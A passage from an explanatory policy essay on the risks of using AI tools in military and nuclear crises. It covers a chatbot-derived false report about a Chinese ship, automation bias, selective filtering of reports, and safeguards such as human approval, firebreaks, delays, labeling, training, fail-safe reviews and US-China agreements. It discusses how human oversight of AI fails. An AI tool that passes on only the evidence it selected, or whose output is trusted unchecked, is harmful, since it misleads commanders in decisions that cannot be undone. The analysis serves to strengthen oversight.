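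A field can do without one of these conditions if it has others. Breast screening has slow feedback, but researchers could wait two years for the results because radiologists could keep working as before. Markets have adversaries, but an exchange can stop trading and cancel the worst trades. In a crisis between two governments, nobody can undo a missile strike, and no higher authority can order both sides to pause.

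Airbus excludes sabotage, terrorism and military action from its accident figures, so the shooting down of Iran Air 655, an Airbus plane, would not count. The low accident rate therefore measures how well automation copes with weather, faults and mistakes, but not with people who are trying to deceive or destroy it.

Public investigations let everyone learn from an accident. Because investigators published what happened to the Air France crew, pilots around the world now train for the same situation. The system is imperfect even in aviation, where IATA, the airlines' trade association, is concerned that delayed investigations are holding back safety, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. By comparison, the public learned about the false report on the Chinese ship only because four people spoke anonymously to a reporter.

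The size of the worst possible accident differs too. The deadliest accident in aviation, a collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Because a single aviation accident can't kill many more people than that, the average accident rate describes most of the risk. A nuclear war could kill many millions, so a low average error rate is much less reassuring in a crisis.

### Crisis tasks that resemble civilian work

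Supporters of AI tools can reply that most of the work in a crisis is routine. Officers track aircraft, translate messages and check equipment every day, and the civilian record is much more relevant to these tasks than to the decision to go to war.

| Task | Practice in peacetime | When staff learn whether the answer was right | How a rival can interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking aircraft | Thousands of flights a day | Within minutes or hours | Jamming, false signals |
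| Translating messages | Thousands of documents | As soon as a second translator checks | Code words, deliberate ambiguity |
| Identifying a ship's cargo | Only ships that inspectors search | After a search | False documents, hidden cargo |
| Judging a rival's intentions | A few crises, none quite alike | Years later or never | Bluffing, secrecy, a change of mind |

Automated checks on aircraft tracking could prevent disasters. On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defense unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian investigators said the crew had not realigned their radar properly after moving it, leaving it 107 degrees off, and had mistaken the airliner for an incoming missile. A program that compared the radar with civilian flight data could have shown that an airliner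 was in the area and that the radar's directions were wrong. Such a program doesn't need to judge anyone's intentions, and engineers could test it daily on ordinary flights.

Translation is also a good candidate, but the sentences that matter most in a crisis can be the hardest to translate. In 1956 Khrushchev told Western ambassadors, in the literal English version, "We will bury you." Many people took it as a threat, though he probably meant that communism would outlast capitalism. A tool that has translated thousands of ordinary documents very well could still mistranslate such a sentence, because the translator has to judge what the speaker intended.

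*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical work, draws a similar division in medicine between tasks such as spotting a growth in an image and open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor combines scattered information into a diagnosis. The breast-screening and colonoscopy trials tested the first kind of task. Finding a missile launcher in a satellite photograph is similar work, but explaining why the launcher has moved takes open-ended reasoning, and a military tool's success at the first is little evidence that it can do the second.

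The task of judging intentions lacks almost all the conditions that made automation safer in other fields. People are unreliable at it too, so an AI tool might still do better, but there would be no track record like Waymo's to show that it did.

Users may trust a tool on one task because it has been reliable on another. If one screen shows an aircraft's position, type and probable intention, an officer who has seen the position proved right thousands of times may trust the intention as well. Position is easy to get right, but nobody knows how often the tool is wrong about intention.

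## Safeguards and what they can change

Governments usually guard against AI errors by requiring a person to approve a tool's recommendations. Approval catches some errors, but a person who sees only what the tool selected cannot notice what the tool left out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 reports arrive about a rival's troops, 12 pointing to an attack and eight to an exercise. Before the reports arrived, the odds of an attack were 1 to 20. Each report of an attack multiplies those odds by 1.5, and each report of an exercise divides them by 1.5. All 20 reports together give about a 20 percent chance of an attack. But if a tool searches for signs of an attack and passes on only ten reports, all pointing to an attack, an officer who weighs those ten correctly will put the chance at 74 percent, even with more time to read them.

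Lists of options have the same weakness. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will choose from an algorithm's list that leaves out more creative solutions. For example, a ranked list of air strikes in October 1962 would have left out the blockade that Kennedy chose. NTI questions whether human control means much if leaders rely on AI assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up. Messmer cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, made many errors and that its operators had too little time to check its output.

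### Limiting tools to tested tasks

AI tools often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in, so one safeguard is to avoid using them in such conditions. CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and for what purpose their staff may use a tool. A command could, for example, let staff use a tool to identify ships in clear weather but not to judge why the ships are there.

Such a limit would have helped with the experimental missile-finding program that failed when it viewed several missiles from above. But someone has to notice that conditions have changed, and that program's own accuracy estimate gave no warning. Language models are harder to limit because users can ask them anything. An analyst allowed to summarize documents with a chatbot can also ask it to interpret a ship's cargo list.

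Software can enforce some limits. Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be a fixed rule that removes early-warning radars and missile submarine bases from every target list. Messmer notes that rule-based systems give the same answer every time, while neural networks, the technology behind language models, may not. Such a rule should therefore be easier to test than the tool it restrains, though it would protect only the sites its designers had listed.

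### Marking AI-written text

A mark on AI-written text would help readers who mistake a chatbot's claim for a trained analyst's judgment, as officers apparently did with the report about the Chinese ship. Such a mark might have exposed their error before anyone planned to board the ship.

A mark on the whole report would soon lose its value. Suppose again that 5 percent of finished reports and 40 percent of a chatbot's unchecked answers are wrong. If analysts use AI to format or translate every report, every report will carry the mark. If one report in ten rests on an unchecked answer, 8.5 percent of marked reports will be wrong (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5). Readers would probably learn to ignore the mark, as the Therac-25's operators learned to ignore its error messages.

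A useful safeguard would be to mark each claim that came from AI and list the tool, the documents it used and the person who checked the claim. This would extend an existing practice, since American intelligence agencies already require analysts to cite their sources in finished reports. But a hurried analyst can leave the mark out, and marks added by software disappear when someone retypes the text. To learn whether marks work, researchers could give one group of officers a false report with marks and another group the same report without them, then compare how many in each group ask for the evidence.

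### Confirmation from a source with different data

Sensor data showed that the missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. The American warning system relies on dual phenomenology, the principle that two kinds of sensors using different physical effects should both detect an attack. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite but not from a radar.

Even a small overlap between sources makes their agreement much weaker confirmation. If two tools are each wrong in 1 case in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 case in 10,000. That rises to about 1 in 900 if a tenth of each tool's errors come from a shared database. Officers therefore need to know where each source gets its data before they treat agreement as confirmation.

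Requiring confirmation also means missing more real attacks. If two independent systems each detect 99 percent of attacks, a leader who waits for both will miss about 2 percent, compared with 1 percent when relying on one. Missing an attack is most dangerous for a government whose forces might not survive it.

No sensor can confirm a rival's intentions. The closest substitute for such confirmation is a second team of analysts who work from the original reports and write their own conclusion before seeing the AI tool's.

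### Training and certifying operators

Training can teach people to trust a machine too much, as it did with the Patriot crews, so better training might correct this. CSET proposes exams for people who use AI tools in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. It also recommends that a responsible-AI officer in each unit record the tool's flaws and users' mistakes, as the services already do with accidents. The West Point cadets' results are encouraging, though their training may not explain them.

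Operators also need practice catching a tool's mistakes, which they seldom see when the tool is accurate. Airport screeners get this practice from software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells them whether they missed one. An intelligence staff could similarly insert false assessments to show commanders what share their reviewers catch. But the staff would have to remove these assessments before they reached anyone who might act on them, to avoid a false alarm like the one NORAD's test data caused in 1979.

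A certificate is less useful once the tool changes, and under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, an officer could pass an exam on one model and soon be using another. The Pentagon has also been slow to identify the people it would train. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the military's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and planned to classify the jobs by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

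### A delay before irreversible acts

A required delay gives people time to check an AI tool's finding. A government could, for example, wait six hours before any boarding or attack that relies on such a finding, except in self-defense.

How much a six-hour delay matters depends on the target. A container ship moving at 20 knots covers 120 nautical miles in that time, and a navy that follows it can still board it. A mobile missile launcher driving at 30 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 180 kilometers. Commanders would therefore resist the delay most strongly for attacks on launchers, where a mistake could be among the most dangerous.

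Waiting seems to have helped in the Cuban missile crisis, and it might have saved the Tornado in 2003. But if nobody looks for new evidence during a delay, the delay only postpones the error, and a rival who knows how long the delay lasts can plan around it. People may also rush to act before a pause begins, as Chinese investors did before trading halts.

For nuclear weapons, a delay is practical only if war plans allow it. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would make false alarms less dangerous, whether or not they involve AI. But the United States and Russia have kept such plans despite the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

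### Keeping manual methods in practice

Staff who always use a tool may be unable to work without it when it fails or an enemy disables it. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS. A headquarters could similarly work one shift in ten without its AI tools. If someone then ran the tools on the same reports, disagreements between the tools and the staff would help reveal new errors by either.

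The evidence from colonoscopies and flying suggests that unused skills can fade, but it does not show how much practice an intelligence staff would need. Practice also cannot make people as fast as software. If a tool handles 2,000 reports an hour and the staff can read 20, they will cover 1 percent of the reports when the tool fails, so they need to decide beforehand which to read first.

### What auditors found at the Pentagon

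The US military has an office for safeguards like these, but it has been understaffed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit dated October 14, 2026, examined the Pentagon's Responsible AI program, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization.

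A council that coordinates the Pentagon's responsible AI program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials said they had other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. The council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for the program.

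GAO also asked ten parts of the military, including the four largest services, about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

- Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the program's principles.
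- Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.

GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI and probably had more. Most of the answers date from the summer of 2025. Empty posts make it less likely that someone will notice a problem that several commands share, though they do not prove that any particular tool is unsafe, because other offices also test AI. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the council's break they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with.

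Special Operations Command was one of the ten. An analyst at its Pacific headquarters later wrote the false report about the Chinese ship. The survey covered only one of the command's uses of AI, so it does not show whether the command had rules for chatbots.

The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the staff shortage.

### Fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants all nuclear-armed countries to conduct fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are regular, independent reviews of how well a country protects its nuclear and related systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations.

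An AI review would cover the launch system as well as intelligence analysis, targeting and other tools that affect what leaders believe. It would also test the assumptions that systems behave largely as designed and that human judgment remains central. NTI points out that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand AI. A review could bring the two groups together to look for faults that neither would find alone.

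The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly support this idea, because reviewers could have recommended NORAD's later repairs before the alarms. But a review every few years cannot keep up with models that change every few months, unless the reviewers also set rules for testing each new model. Governments would keep most of the findings secret, so rivals would have to trust that the reviews were thorough.

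### What the United States and China have agreed

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reported that China's official summary included a similar statement about nuclear weapons.

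This agreement allows an AI tool to detect the supposed attack, assess it and draft the options, as long as a person decides whether to launch. Its wording is therefore narrower than Messmer's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. It does not define human control, provide for verification or cover conventional attacks that might lead to nuclear war.

The leaders' meeting in Washington in September 2026 added little on military AI. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI ("super intelligence" in the Trump administration's preferred term) and a channel for AI incidents. The quoted passages do not mention weapons or define an incident. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to China,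 the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. A working channel could help after an error like the one about the ship, if the government at fault was willing to admit it.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The reported agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

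| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms on military AI | Human control over nuclear use, and prudent development | None specific to military AI | People involved in military decisions, and no autonomy in major actions |
| Basis | White House readout, echoed by China | Statements from both governments | Bessent's account |
| New arrangements | None in the readout | AI dialogue, incident channel and planned military memorandum | Not explained |

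Even if both governments follow the Shenzhen terms exactly, people can still act on bad information. The plan to board the Chinese ship would have complied with them, because people wrote the report, believed it and prepared the operation.

### Whether safeguards survive pressure

All these safeguards take time, staff or money, so commanders may drop them in a crisis. The Pentagon let its council lapse because of other work, even though there was no emergency. Its January 2026 strategy then called for a "wartime footing" and put speed first. Competition between governments adds to the pressure. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because both value AI for global competition.

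Extra staff can reduce the delay. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours of work, but 50 reviewers could finish in less than three and a half hours. Extra staff do not help if the decision depends on a single report and the only person who can check it is asleep.

Supporters of safeguards reply that commanders get more use from a tool when they trust that someone has checked it. The Pentagon likewise argued in its 2022 plan that responsible AI reduces hesitancy and so speeds adoption. The Patriot shootings support this view, since better checks beforehand might have been less of a burden than the restrictions that followed.

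But a reputation for safety can increase trust without making the tool more accurate, as the description "extensively tested" did among the West Point cadets. A certificate from a superficial test could therefore do harm by leading officers to check the tool less.

Governments can test tools, train operators and install independent sensors before a crisis, when speed matters less, and a commander in a hurry cannot undo that work. A required delay or second opinion is easier to skip because it takes time during the crisis itself. A rule could allow only a senior commander to waive these checks and require a written reason. But the commander might waive the delay because of the very report it was meant to give people time to check.
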